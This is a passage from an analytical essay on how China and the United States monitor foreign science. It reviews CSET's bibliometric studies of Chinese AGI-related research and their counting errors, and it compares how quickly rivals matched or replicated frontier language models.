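Once the material arrived, staff would translate and index it for a paper store or a database, or process it directly for the customer. An analyst would extract the part about the nose cone. According to the editor's synopsis of Liang (1998), *On Methods and Practice of Military Intelligence on Electronic Sciences & Technologies*, an article by a Chinese practitioner, good analysis depends on rich sources and on the quality of the analysts. After delivery, the collector would ask the engineer whether the answer had helped. Huo and Wang warn in their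 chapter *Methods and Techniques of Obtaining Information* that collectors easily neglect this last step.

Some of the best material came from American mistakes. Huo and Wang describe a 1970s review of secret nuclear documents in which officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory went through 388,000 documents in 33 days, each reviewing about two a minute. According to Huo and Wang, about 19,400 documents became public in error, and at least eight of them contained highly secret material on thermonuclear weapons. They concluded that collectors should check such sources regularly rather than rely on luck to find the next mistake.

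Huo and Wang's textbook is mostly a plan for reform, and readers who take it as a description of daily work will overrate the system of 1991. CSET is impressed by the Chinese emphasis on measurement and contact with customers. But Huo and Wang proposed measures, such as the probability of obtaining the needed material before the customer's deadline, because collectors still judged their success by the quantity collected or by whether somebody called it useful. They also wrote that results were largely a matter of chance and that duplicate collection occurred everywhere.

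### Sixty thousand or a hundred thousand

CSET has published two estimates of how many people do this work. *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, a 2020 memo by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, put the number at more than 60,000, and the 2021 report put it at about 100,000. China almost certainly didn't hire 40,000 people in between, so the difference probably comes from who was counted. Older Chinese figures collected by Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi help to test both estimates.

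| Year | Number of people | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | More than 25,000 | Staff of S&T intelligence institutes |
| 1985 | 60,000 | The same, plus some 3,000 "basic cells" in companies and laboratories |
| 1995 | About 20,000 | Staff of 433 institutes |
| 2005 | 15,782 | Staff of 353 institutes |
| 2020 | More than 60,000 | Open-source collectors and analysts |
| 2021 | About 100,000 | Collectors, analysts and field operatives |

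The 2020 estimate matches a total that Miao Qihao, a former director of ISTIC's Shanghai branch, gave for 1985. If it comes from him, it was 35 years old, though it could still be about right. The 1985 figures imply roughly 12 people in each basic cell, and *China's Use of Open Sources* puts the later number of cells at about 3,600. If the cells stayed the same size, they would employ about 42,000 people, and adding the institutes' 2005 staff would bring the total to about 58,000. This total is rough, and most of it comes from small offices inside companies, where staff counted as "full time" may not be.

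CSET's figure of 100,000 includes field operatives. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) lists three kinds of "S&T intelligence workers": staff of the open-source network, members of business-intelligence groups, and talent spotters attached to factories and laboratories. It lists science diplomats separately, although *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) describes diplomats in 52 countries who also monitor breakthroughs. Because the total includes talent spotters, it covers recruitment as well as reading and should not be compared with a count of American analysts who only read.

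The institutes were shrinking. Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi attribute the decline to automation, and point out that the number of staff per 100 research personnel rose from 3.14 in 1997 to 5.62 in 2005. But the 2005 ratio implies a research workforce of only about 281,000, when China had more than a million people in research and development. The comparison therefore seems to cover only state institutes. Many of these became companies in those years, and that change alone could have raised the ratio.

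Figures from this literature also change as people repeat them. CSET's *Rise of Open-Source Intelligence Tests U.S. Spies* (2022), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, calls all 100,000 people "analysts". A report from 2000 that Information Security News reposted quotes Huo and Wang as writing that people "in foreign countries" believe that 80 percent or more of intelligence can come from public materials. The *Taipei Times* (1999) had presented this as a claim that open sources could supply about 80 percent of what the Chinese military needs.

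### How much China gained

Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi write that by the early 1960s the network was giving critical support to China's work on nuclear weapons, satellites and military computers. This is plausible, but the same chapter acknowledges that Soviet advisers and Chinese scientists trained abroad were also helping. To separate the effect of reading from that help, a historian would need to know which documents the designers requested, which they received and what they then changed.

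Huo and Wang themselves report that many important people in China gave information work only a "supplemental" role. Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi infer that some scientists preferred to do their own research, and suspect that many of them emigrated. A simpler explanation is that some officials doubted the work's value. Hannas and Chang argue that China clearly sees a benefit, because it has reached parity in many fields and keeps paying for access to foreign technology. The payments show that the leadership believes in the programme, but not how much of the parity came from reading foreign research.

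Much of the English-language evidence comes from a small group of people who often work together. Hannas co-wrote the 2013 chapter, the 2019 study, the 2020 memo and the 2021 report, and journalists covering the subject often quote him. Puglisi worked on several of the same publications, and she and Mulvenon commented on the draft of the 2019 study. Both also have chapters in a later book on Chinese technology transfer by Hannas, Chang and colleagues. The group reads Chinese sources that few others use, which is a good reason to rely on their work, but their agreement with each other is not independent confirmation.

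Hannas and Chang are also more open about weaknesses than people who repeat their numbers. They concede that much of the wider transfer network is disorganised and duplicative, and that outsiders usually cannot trace a tailored collection effort to the office that ordered it. They also call China's reputation as a copycat overstated, whereas the 2013 chapter referred to the "paramount role of mimicry". In CSET's *The US Could Learn Something From China's Spy Tactics*, Hannas calls the gathering of open material "arguably the most benign aspect" of the Chinese effort.

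Brazil (2025), in *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition*, places more emphasis on smuggling, false declarations about who will use a product, and the recruitment of talent. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, describes China as a leader in shaping world science whose own political controls and data rules hold it back, and warns the United States against isolating itself scientifically. Neither denies that China reads foreign research on a large scale. Any disagreement with CSET is about how much that reading matters.

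### The Shenzhen platform

In early 2024 Newsweek reported that China was building an AI platform called "Supermind" to track millions of scientists and acquire breakthrough technologies for industry and the military. The platform belongs to the International Science and Technology Information Center in Shenzhen. The centre promised on its website 300 million papers, 120 million patents and the profiles of 130 million scholars, drawn from about a dozen large databases, including those of Elsevier and Springer. Brain science and brain-inspired intelligence are among its eight priority fields. One anonymous source with close knowledge of the project told Newsweek that it had cost $280 million, most of it paid by the city government.

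The centre describes itself more mildly in a text that CSET translated as *International Science and Technology Information Center* (2024). Its first service is free access to six foreign literature databases for researchers throughout the city, which any good university library provides for its own staff. It also offers software that analyses research trends. Its service least like a library's is a system that profiles scientists worldwide and helps government, companies and universities find, evaluate, recruit and hire them. The Chinese name of one of the centre's departments includes both *qingbao* and *xinxi*, another word for information, so its founders evidently saw some difference between them.

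Much of Newsweek's account therefore agrees with the centre's own, apart from the cost and the military purpose. It is unclear how well the platform works, since no outsider has audited the 130 million profiles and only people with a Shenzhen internet address can use it. Kevin Gamache, who is responsible for research security at Texas A&M University, told Newsweek he had seen nothing comparable and expected China to make much better decisions with it. Hannas was less surprised, and said some private American companies already used such tools.

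China and other countries do not have equal access to each other's research. Newsweek reports that in April 2023 the Chinese government restricted much foreign access to CNKI, the country's leading database of scientific literature.

### Soviet abstracts and American translations

The Soviet Union built a central service for reading foreign research before China did. In 1952 its Academy of Sciences founded the institute later known as VINITI, which paid thousands of scientists to write short Russian summaries of papers from around the world and printed them in a journal of abstracts. Soviet scientists could then follow foreign work without knowing English or German. The bibliography in Huo and Wang's *Sources and Techniques* lists a translated work by an "A. H. Mihaylov", probably Aleksandr Mikhailov, VINITI's long-serving director. Chinese specialists therefore seem to have studied the Soviet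 approach.

VINITI's main product was the same for every subscriber. According to Miao, the Chinese system combined ordinary library work with intelligence from the start, so it could research a question for a single customer. After Sputnik, some Americans wanted a central institute like VINITI. In 1958, President Eisenhower's science advisers recommended that the government instead coordinate the abstracting services that American societies, companies and agencies already ran.

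American open-source intelligence began in 1941, when the government started recording and translating foreign radio broadcasts through what became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS). The service moved to the CIA after the war and also covered the foreign press, while a sister organisation translated technical literature. Scholars could read many of the translations. The government absorbed FBIS into a new Open Source Center in 2005, ended the public subscription service at the end of 2013, and renamed the centre the Open Source Enterprise in 2015.

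Chhabra and colleagues argue that American agencies have neglected open sources since the Cold War because they favour their own secret collection. In China, by contrast, CSET wrote in 2021 that open-source work was the "INT" of first resort. In 2024 ODNI used almost the same phrase as the title of its strategy for 2024 to 2026. The strategy's goals are to acquire data jointly and share it, coordinate collection between agencies, develop new tools and train staff. None of these general reforms creates a body dedicated to foreign science. But the head of the Open Source Enterprise said in 2023 that the CIA was developing an AI tool to handle public material, and a person familiar with the matter told Newsweek that this included science and technology.

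### A centre outside the intelligence agencies

Chhabra and colleagues wanted the National S&T Analysis Center to be independent, like the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research. They opposed placing it in the intelligence agencies because those agencies work under Title 50 of the US Code, which makes it hard for them to share findings with universities, companies and local authorities, or to compare foreign capabilities with American ones. Such comparisons matter because a minister who learns that China has a certain battery needs to know whether her own country has a better one.

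CSET's 2021 report repeated the proposal and argued that the American centre could not be much smaller than China's system, even though the United States did more of its own research. China both follows and transfers foreign science, so the centre would have to follow Chinese research as well as whatever China was acquiring elsewhere. This argument about scope is reasonable, but it makes the proposal more expensive, and the 1958 objection still applies. Commercial databases already hold most of the papers, and the Shenzhen platform depends on them.

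The government does not seem to have taken up the idea by September 2023, when CSET's *The PRC's Efforts Abroad* was still urging it to give priority to open-source work on science and technology. In 2026 an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, proposed a more modest remedy for a related problem. It called on the government to restore FBIS's public role and to use existing institutions such as the Library of Congress to translate foreign military and political writing.

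### When military writing dries up

The article's author complains that outsiders are running out of authoritative Chinese military texts. The main guide to the army's strategic thinking, *Science of Military Strategy*, has gone through six editions in four decades. The author considers the 2013 edition the most authoritative and finds that the 2020 edition mostly repeats earlier thinking. Analysts still depend on a 2006 textbook for how the army would fight a campaign, such as a blockade or an island landing. Chinese officers at a recent unofficial dialogue suggested that no new edition of the strategy book was coming.

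New rules have made other material scarcer. On 8 February 2025 China's internet regulator published measures that restrict who may share military information online and what they may share. The banned subjects include undisclosed defence technology, weapons tests and the organisation of units. The author sees early signs that the rules are discouraging people from sharing information, but says analysts are still assessing the effects.

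Analysts respond by piecing together partial sources, such as journal articles, newspapers, official announcements and social media. These are often full of political jargon or vague about how the army would use a technology in war. Competent analysts can draw different conclusions from them, and weaker ones tend to assume that Chinese officers think like American officers. Procurement notices and job adverts, which Reuters and Brazil used, are more concrete because buyers have to specify what they want, but they contain little about tactics. Analysts can also treat a sudden halt in publication as a clue, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did when American papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing. However, an army may stop publishing for mundane reasons, such as an unfinished reorganisation.

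The shortage is mostly of doctrine. The Chinese army keeps quiet about how it would use drones and robots, but Chinese engineers still publish papers about them in international journals to advance their careers.

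## Counting and mapping papers to judge a country's progress

Chinese engineers publish far more papers than any foreign ministry could read, so analysts count the papers, sort them by subject and trace who co-wrote them. This is bibliometrics, the study of research through its papers, authors, institutions and citations. It can show fairly well which subjects a country's researchers work on and where, but it shows much less about how far they have got, which is usually what a minister wants to know.

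CSET published five studies of this kind between 2020 and 2025, all about China and all co-written by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang. The studies describe their methods in enough detail for readers to check much of the reasoning and, in places, disagree with it. All five cover research that might contribute to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person.

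### From a question to a set of papers

An analyst has to start by defining the target. In 2023 CSET wanted to know whether Chinese scientists were working towards AGI, as some claimed. It chose a dozen areas related to human cognition, including memory, common-sense reasoning and learning from a few examples, and treated advanced research on them as a step towards AGI. This choice partly determines the result, because a paper on learning from a few examples can count towards AGI even if its method is only meant for detecting faulty bottle caps.

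Next she needs search terms in each language. An English phrase may have several Chinese equivalents, and Chinese researchers may never use the literal translation, so CSET tested its translations in both directions. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) published an earlier keyword list that shows how easily this step goes wrong. For "architecture search", an automatic way of designing neural networks, they gave a Chinese term for the architecture of buildings. They also included "relative strength index (RSI)", a stock-market indicator, probably because RSI also stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself. They called the list a first attempt and invited experts to improve it.

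The analyst then runs the terms through several databases, because none covers everything. CSET's merged collection included commercial indexes such as Web of Science, preprints, and the Chinese database CNKI. The analyst removes duplicates, then she or an expert discards irrelevant papers. In 2023 CSET kept machine-learning papers aimed at cognitive abilities and dropped neuroscience papers in which AI played little part.

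The search terms will have missed some relevant papers, so the analyst looks for more by checking the good papers' authors, references and funding codes. This can double the size of the collection. CSET chose its starting papers with a scoring system. An expert's approval was worth two points, and a well-ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads were worth one each. A paper needed three points to qualify. The system saved time, but it favours established researchers, because a paper with only the expert's approval would fall one point short.

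After working out which names belong to the same person, the analyst can map who works with whom. Each author or institution is a point, and each joint paper thickens the line between two of them. Thick lines suggest regular partners, and a person whose lines connect two separate clusters may be bringing methods from one to the other. A separate map of citations shows whose work other people use. Neither map shows how much a link matters, since two people may share a paper after years of joint experiments or because one lent the other a student. Somebody who knows the field therefore finishes by reading a good part of the collection and forming a judgment.

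### Why most search results are irrelevant

A count most easily goes wrong during filtering. Suppose a search returns 10,000 papers, of which 200 are relevant. A filter, which could be a keyword rule, a trained classifier or a human reader, recognises 90 percent of the relevant papers (its recall) and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the others (its false-positive rate). It therefore returns 180 relevant papers and 490 irrelevant ones, so only about 27 percent of its results are relevant. This happens because the search returned 49 irrelevant papers for every relevant one, so even a small false-positive rate produces many mistakes.

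The same arithmetic can produce a false trend. If the database doubles to 20,000 papers while the number of relevant ones stays at 200, the filter returns 180 relevant papers and 990 irrelevant ones. The total rises from 670 to 1,170, and an analyst using the raw results would report 75 percent growth in a field that had not grown.

Filtering the results a second time raises the share of relevant papers. If a second filter had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep 162 relevant papers and about 25 irrelevant ones from the 670, making about 87 percent of the final set relevant. In practice, two filters often make mistakes on the same papers, for example because both respond to the phrase "brain-inspired", so the gain is smaller.

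The papers that the first filter missed are harder to find. The 20 lost papers are among 9,330 rejected ones, so a random sample of 500 rejects would contain one of them on average. About a third of such samples would contain none, and the analyst might then conclude that she had missed nothing. Showing that a filter has high recall therefore requires either a large sample or a separate list of papers that it should have found.

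In *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024) searched for "brain-computer interface" in English and Chinese and found 1,562 papers from 2020 to 2022 with at least one author in China. They wanted only papers relevant to enhancing healthy people's minds, not to restoring a function that a patient had lost. Two experts judged each paper independently, and both accepted 106, or 6.8 percent. Most of the rest were presumably about brain-computer interfaces, but no search term could separate the two purposes.

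The team added 35 papers from other sources and searched for further work by the authors. This produced 473 candidates, of which the experts kept 370. According to Hannas and colleagues, the experts rejected 93.2 percent of the papers found by keyword and only 21.8 percent of those found through authors. This comparison overstates the advantage of the second method, because a paper needed approval from both experts in the first round but from only one in the second. Under the stricter rule, the experts would have rejected at least 45 percent of the second batch.

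Searching through authors was still far more efficient than searching by keyword, and it produced most of the final 663 papers. But it mainly finds colleagues of people the analyst already knows about. Both methods can miss a group that works alone and uses its own vocabulary.

Language models can take over much of the first reading. Unlike a keyword search, a model can apply a definition such as "enhancement beyond restoring lost function" to every abstract in a database, in both languages. The AI agent that sorted NeurIPS papers for Salunkhe and colleagues did similar work. Analysts still need to measure the models' errors, and an accuracy figure from one subject can mislead in another. The filter described above would have been right 82 percent of the time if 2,000 of the 10,000 papers had been relevant. CSET has been slow to change its method. As late as December 2025, Hannas, Chang and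 colleagues (2025) still searched titles and abstracts for five fixed phrases, such as "embodied intelligence" and its Chinese equivalent, for *China's Embodied AI*.

### Matching names to people

Chinese names are especially hard to match to individuals. A name written in characters usually identifies a person fairly well, but English-language journals print it in pinyin, the official alphabetic spelling, and normally leave out the tones. About 7,000 characters are in common use, but Mandarin has only 1,280 distinct syllables, and perhaps a third as many without tones. Some syllables correspond to dozens of characters. When a journal prints only initials, even more people share the same printed name. The computer scientist Zhu Songchun, for example, may appear as "Zhu, S.", as may many others.

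In 2023 CSET failed to match 30 percent of the first authors in English-language publications to their names in Chinese characters. Hannas has written a book on Chinese script and has worked on this problem for decades, so an automatic system with the same information would probably struggle too. The unmatched names barely affect a national total. They matter much more for identifying the leading scientists, because two people can be counted as one prolific author, or one person as two minor ones.

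Error rates matter most in vetting, when an official checks whether a particular academic has links to a foreign army. Suppose an agency automatically screened 10,000 researchers, 50 of whom had a worrying link. With the same error rates as the paper filter, it would correctly flag 45 people and wrongly flag about 498, so only one flag in 12 would be right. An irrelevant paper wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a researcher can lose a grant because of a wrong flag, so a person should check the evidence before anybody acts on it.

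Even after a correct match, analysts must decide what counts as a link to the PLA. Hannas and colleagues found 50 relevant papers with authors in both China and the United States. Four involved the "Seven Sons", a group of Chinese universities that do technical work for the PLA. The PLA does not run them directly, and most of their students are civilians. The study also mentions two universities with a more distant connection. Both are affiliated with an AI laboratory whose oversight board includes a military university. A program that followed such chains far enough could link much of Chinese science to the PLA, along with any American who had published with those scientists.

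### What CSET found

*China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), the earliest of the five studies, covered brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces and connectomics (the mapping of connections in the brain). The five collections of papers differ too much in language, period and selection to form a single series.

| Study | Subject | Material | Final collection |
|---|---|---|---|
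| Hannas and colleagues, 2020 | AI and brain research | Chinese-language journals, 2010 to 2019 | 561 papers on brain-inspired AI, 827 on connectomics, 798 on brain-computer interfaces |
| Hannas and colleagues, 2022 | General AI | Websites, conferences, journals and news | Descriptions of some 30 organisations, and a pilot database |
| CSET, 2023 | Cognitive AI | Papers in Chinese and English, mostly 2018 to 2022 | 850 papers |
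| Hannas and colleagues, 2024 | Brain-computer interfaces for healthy people | Papers in both languages, 2020 to 2023, and patents | 663 papers and 114 patents |
| Hannas and colleagues, 2025 | Embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, drones and vehicles | Papers in both languages, January 2022 to September 2025 | Counts by quarter and institution, led by Tsinghua University with 43 |

In 2020 Hannas and colleagues reported that Chinese papers on brain-inspired AI had risen from 58 in 2015 to 102 in 2016, when a national programme began, and to 112 in 2019. They took this as support for other evidence that China was making a serious effort to combine AI with neuroscience. Part of the rise was probably due to relabelling. Connectomics papers declined after 2016, and Hannas and colleagues attribute this to researchers' increasing use of the brain-inspired label, which made the two fields hard to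 separate. Jennifer Wang, the study's neuroscience expert, wrote that provincial institutes had happily taken the extra money and continued their existing research, although she also described a core of scientists with a real interest in the subject. Papers across the study's three fields increased by 40 percent, from 216 in 2015 to 303 in 2019, while those on brain-inspired AI alone increased by 93 percent.

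The authors also sorted the 561 brain-inspired papers by keyword into ten difficult problems, such as imagination and learning without forgetting. They could place 352 of the papers, and found work on all ten problems. The keywords show what the researchers who wrote those papers were trying to do, or at least what they wanted readers to think they were doing, but not whether any of it worked. The study found no sign that a breakthrough to AGI was close.

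The team sent nearly 850 of the scientists a questionnaire about their views in early 2020, partly during the Chinese New Year holiday and the first weeks of the Covid outbreak. Only 49 replied. Of these, 74 percent expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI someday, but most of the respondents had studied or worked abroad and may have been unusually willing to answer an American think tank. The main text of the 2022 report repeats the 74 percent figure without the number of respondents.

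The CSET study of 2023 concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. The 850 papers it collected had more than 2,000 authors and covered all twelve areas, which establishes that many Chinese scientists were working on relevant problems. The papers cannot show what share of Chinese AI research such work made up, because CSET chose advanced papers and deliberately left out thousands on routine uses such as self-driving cars and face recognition.

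CSET also found that five Beijing institutions accounted for 587 papers, or about 70 percent of the collection. That share is almost certainly too high, because 587 is the sum of the five institutions' separate totals, and a paper with authors at both Peking University and Tsinghua is counted twice. The study gives an average of 3.9 papers for each of its 370 Chinese institutions, which adds up to more than 1,400 papers in a collection of 850, so the average paper was counted about 1.7 times. Double counting is especially likely among the five Beijing institutions because they work closely together. Even with a lower share, Beijing is probably still the main centre.

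The 2024 study relied more on expert reading, which makes its conclusions more useful. It concluded that Chinese research on interfaces outside the skull was about as good as that of other scientifically advanced countries, and that research on implants had been behind but was catching up. The two experts were struck by how many papers tried to detect people's emotions from brain signals. There were also papers on flying drones by thought, which an analyst who only counted titles might report as military progress. One of the experts, the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber, said that controlling vehicles this way is a gimmick for healthy people for now, because manual controls work much better. He based his comparison with foreign research on his general knowledge of the field, because the team did not collect a matching set of American papers.

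Foreign help appeared to matter less than some American officials might expect. About 84 percent of the papers came from Chinese institutions alone, and the share with foreign co-authors declined slightly from 19 percent in 2020. These figures measure only joint authorship, so they don't reflect how much Chinese groups learn by reading American papers and building on them, as Unitree's founder did.

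The number of papers in the embodied AI study rose from the middle of 2023 and spiked in the second quarter of 2025, right after China's annual government work report named embodied intelligence for the first time in March 2025. Researchers had an obvious reason to put the phrase in their abstracts, and the search would have missed a paper on robot learning that did not use it. Hannas and colleagues also connect a brief rise in the first quarter of 2023 with the opening of research centres in Beijing and Shanghai. But their own timeline shows that the Beijing centre opened in November of that year, too late to have caused the rise.

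CSET several times treats agreement between its studies as confirmation. In 2023 it noted that 17 of the 20 organisations it had identified a year earlier appeared among the new papers, with far more publications than average. In 2024 it found eight of the ten brain-interface organisations from the same earlier list. Some of this agreement resulted from the search methods, because the 2023 team searched for papers by leading scientists from its previous work, and the 2024 team started with some 20 organisations and 50 people it already knew. A study by an independent group that started with different names would be a better test.

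None of the studies applies the same method to another country, so a reader cannot tell whether 850 Chinese papers are many or few, or whether China is gaining on other countries. The 2022 report explicitly excludes comparisons of China's capabilities with other nations', and CSET wrote in 2023 that such a comparison would be useful but was not its goal. The five studies are therefore only weak evidence of a race, though they are good evidence of what Chinese researchers are interested in.

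### The pilot watchboard

Paper counts describe past research, but a government would prefer advance warning. The 2022 report was written mainly to describe a prototype watchboard, a regularly updated set of indicators that alerts analysts to a coming development. Hannas and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary monitoring, which they call "observation without expectation". A watchboard needs a defined event. Analysts have indicators for a nuclear weapons programme because they know what one looks like, but nobody agrees on what AGI would look like, so the team had to collect its indicators from the literature on AGI and AI safety.

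One of its lists covers general signs, including larger budgets and buildings, concentrations of computing power, recruitment of specialists from abroad, suspicious procurement, movements of known researchers, and more breeding of monkeys for experiments. Another covers research topics such as brain implants, whole-brain simulation, and machine learning that reuses old skills instead of learning each new one from scratch. The third is the bilingual keyword list.

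Many of these signs would also appear at any large AI company, including an American one, and the lists include no threshold at which an analyst should worry. Expressions of intent count as a sign, and so does the disappearance of a researcher or a line of research. Including both is reasonable, because either can be meaningful, but then almost any change can count as a warning. The authors said they were not yet trying to measure progress, only to establish who was doing what.

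Behind the alerts was a database of people and organisations, with their characteristics and the connections between them. The team filled it from four sources:

- its own list of Chinese organisations working on general AI
- Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009
- staff of brain-inspired AI institutes, confirmed by their email addresses
- authors found through a limited search of Chinese journals

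The system would periodically search this database, the large collections of papers, the web and news feeds for the keywords. Software would remove duplicates and rank the results, and a person would decide which to investigate or add. The system was meant to model Chinese AI research rather than collect everything written about it. Occasional surveys of experts would be used to give the more important terms more weight.

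They report one success and one failure. The success was Xiamen University, which had ended an AGI project in 2011 and which another researcher, Seth Baum, had dropped from his worldwide survey of such projects. Searches in 2021 found a new AI institute there, professors who spoke about AGI, and 93 papers written jointly with the technology company Tencent. This is fairly weak evidence of success, because the joint papers could be about anything and they concede that they found no "hot" AGI programme, although they thought the university was moving back in that direction. They also suspected the university before they searched, so the case shows that the database was useful for research but not that it could give warning.

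The monitoring failed in Wuhan, and this failure is more instructive. While compiling Chinese grants for AI and brain research in 2020, the analysts found one of $10.2 million to a scientist at a Wuhan university. The average grant in 2018 was about $118,000. They left the large grant out of their totals because of its unusual size and did not give it further thought. In May 2021 they also missed the opening of an AI computing centre in the city. They took notice only in July, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute announced a general AI project that would use the centre.

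The team therefore removed some of the evidence it had. Dropping an extreme value makes sense when calculating an average, but a warning system is meant to find extreme values, so the same data needs to be handled separately for each task.

A high paper count can also be weaker evidence of AI progress than it looks. Wuhan University's School of Information Management ranked first for AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 and second in 2020, with 1,249 papers. The authors were surprised that they had overlooked the school. But schools of this kind traditionally train librarians and data managers. Much of their output may apply AI to catalogues and citations instead of advancing it, and a raw count does not separate the two.

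The pilot does not seem to have become a continuous service. In 2022 the authors asked for a team of 11 people to run it, and said that 100,000 people do such work for China. A year later CSET wrote that it could not sustain such labour-intensive work alone. In March 2024 Hannas and colleagues still described feeding their data into a watchboard as an aim, and they repeated an offer to help any allied, non-commercial body that would build one. By December 2025 they were calling for a broad monitoring effort, perhaps modelled on China's. If the watchboard had been running, these studies would presumably have reported what it found.

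The 2022 report makes a good argument for building a monitoring system anyway. Accurate monitoring could prevent a panic over AI like the one in the 1950s and 1960s, when Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. To do that, the system would have to record failures and abandoned projects as carefully as successes, and track other countries by the same rules. The pilot tracked only China, and its lists are mostly reasons for alarm.

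### What the papers leave out

Companies are the largest gap in paper counts. Many have reasons to keep their best work private, and some publish little. China Unicom, a state-owned telephone operator with 11 papers, was the only company among the 25 institutions with the most papers in the embodied AI study. Robot makers such as Unitree were absent, so the ranking would mislead anyone who used it to judge Chinese robotics.

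Patents only partly fill the gap. In the brain-interface study, the 114 relevant patents revealed no institutions that were missing from the papers, but they did change the ranking. South China University of Technology ranked first in patents, with 26, but twelfth in papers, which suggests that some institutions focus more on products than others do.

Armies also withhold some of their research. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology contributed 24 papers to the same collection, but these show only what its scientists are willing to publish, and an analyst must guess at the rest. CSET acknowledges that countries do not normally share strategic research and that publications may therefore give an incomplete picture.

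Uneven coverage can look like a real difference between countries or years. The 2020 study used only Chinese-language journals, so it would have missed a scientist who had progressed from those journals to international conferences. The 2023 team included English papers but could not get the full text of Chinese theses, although their titles suggested that a higher proportion might be relevant. The databases in CSET's merged collection also changed between 2022 and 2025. China's restrictions on foreign access to CNKI could have a similar effect, since foreigners could find fewer papers even if Chinese scientists were writing as many as before.

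A country's paper count can rise without the country becoming more capable. If a university rewards the number of papers, its researchers can split one result into three. They can also describe old work in new terms when a ministry funds a fashionable subject. Fake papers inflate the count too, and according to CSET, they were a problem in China for decades.

Analysts try to account for the quality of papers using journal rankings, citations and downloads, as CSET did in its scoring system, but these measures are rough. Citations take years to accumulate, so they are least informative about the newest work, which governments most want to know about. They also measure attention, which a paper can attract by being wrong or by providing a dataset that many researchers need. A more direct test is whether another group can reproduce a paper's result.

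## How fast published results are reproduced

Replication lag is the time between a result's first appearance and its reproduction by another group. It can be short for a single robot part. Ben Katz found copies of his actuator on sale within six months. Most systematic measurements concern language models, because researchers can give every model the same tests and compare release dates. Most of these studies measure how long a rival took to build something about as good, by any method, rather than strict replication. Their results can change by months depending on how they define "about as good".

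### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, traces how the ability to build such models spread in nine case studies. Cottier called a model GPT-3-like if it used all its parameters for every word, learned by predicting text, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. He concedes in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* that this threshold is only a rough guide to a model's ability, because developers can waste computing power.

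Cottier counted a model as a replication only if a second group trained a network of the same design from scratch and came within 2 percent of the original's scores. Meta did this with OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried but had not succeeded. Most groups instead did what Cottier calls incremental research, changing an existing method slightly to get a comparable or better model. DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, after only seven months. The 23-month delay is therefore weak evidence of how hard GPT-3 was to match, because the laboratories best able to copy it preferred to build something else.

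The seven months run to December 2020, when DeepMind produced Gopher. DeepMind published it a year later, so an outsider relying on publications would have measured 19 months. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back its paper for nine months and that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for four, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thinks both delays probably slowed the spread significantly, but he did not calculate by how much.

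Money was the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for the model, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, and that Meta spent $6 million two years later. Meta had more efficient chips and could use software and advice that others had since published. In a typical project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries (90 percent range 3 to 81), excluding the cost of recruiting.

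Skill came second and could partly replace money. With a computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and machines to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a group had room for more mistakes, and about four people with two years' combined experience of training large language models would have been enough.

Cottier did not consider knowledge of the methods a significant obstacle, because most of it was public. He found that DeepMind and Google already had the money, data and engineers, but did not appreciate how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest accelerator, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. For a rich rival, the most valuable part of the paper was probably the evidence that the project was worth its cost. OpenAI could have left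 out the method and still revealed this, especially once it let customers use the model.

These weights are one researcher's judgment of a few cases. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the same series, Cottier expected the pattern to change for later models.

### Open models against closed ones

Analysts now mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights and sell access. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

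For each day in the period, they took the open model with the highest score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the results. They counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

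This rule is generous. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5. Their margins of error overlap so much that Kimi could count as having caught up under the rule. When Edwards and Emberson required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Noisier scores also make the lag look shorter under this rule, because a real difference is then harder to demonstrate.

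Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But private tests may underrate open models, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

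Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, trailed American models depend on the choice of test. On DeepSeek's reported benchmarks, it was about two months behind. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI used a method from exam scoring that estimates each model's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, δ, together. The model's chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises with ability. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a private programming test built by CAISI, they scored 44 and 60.

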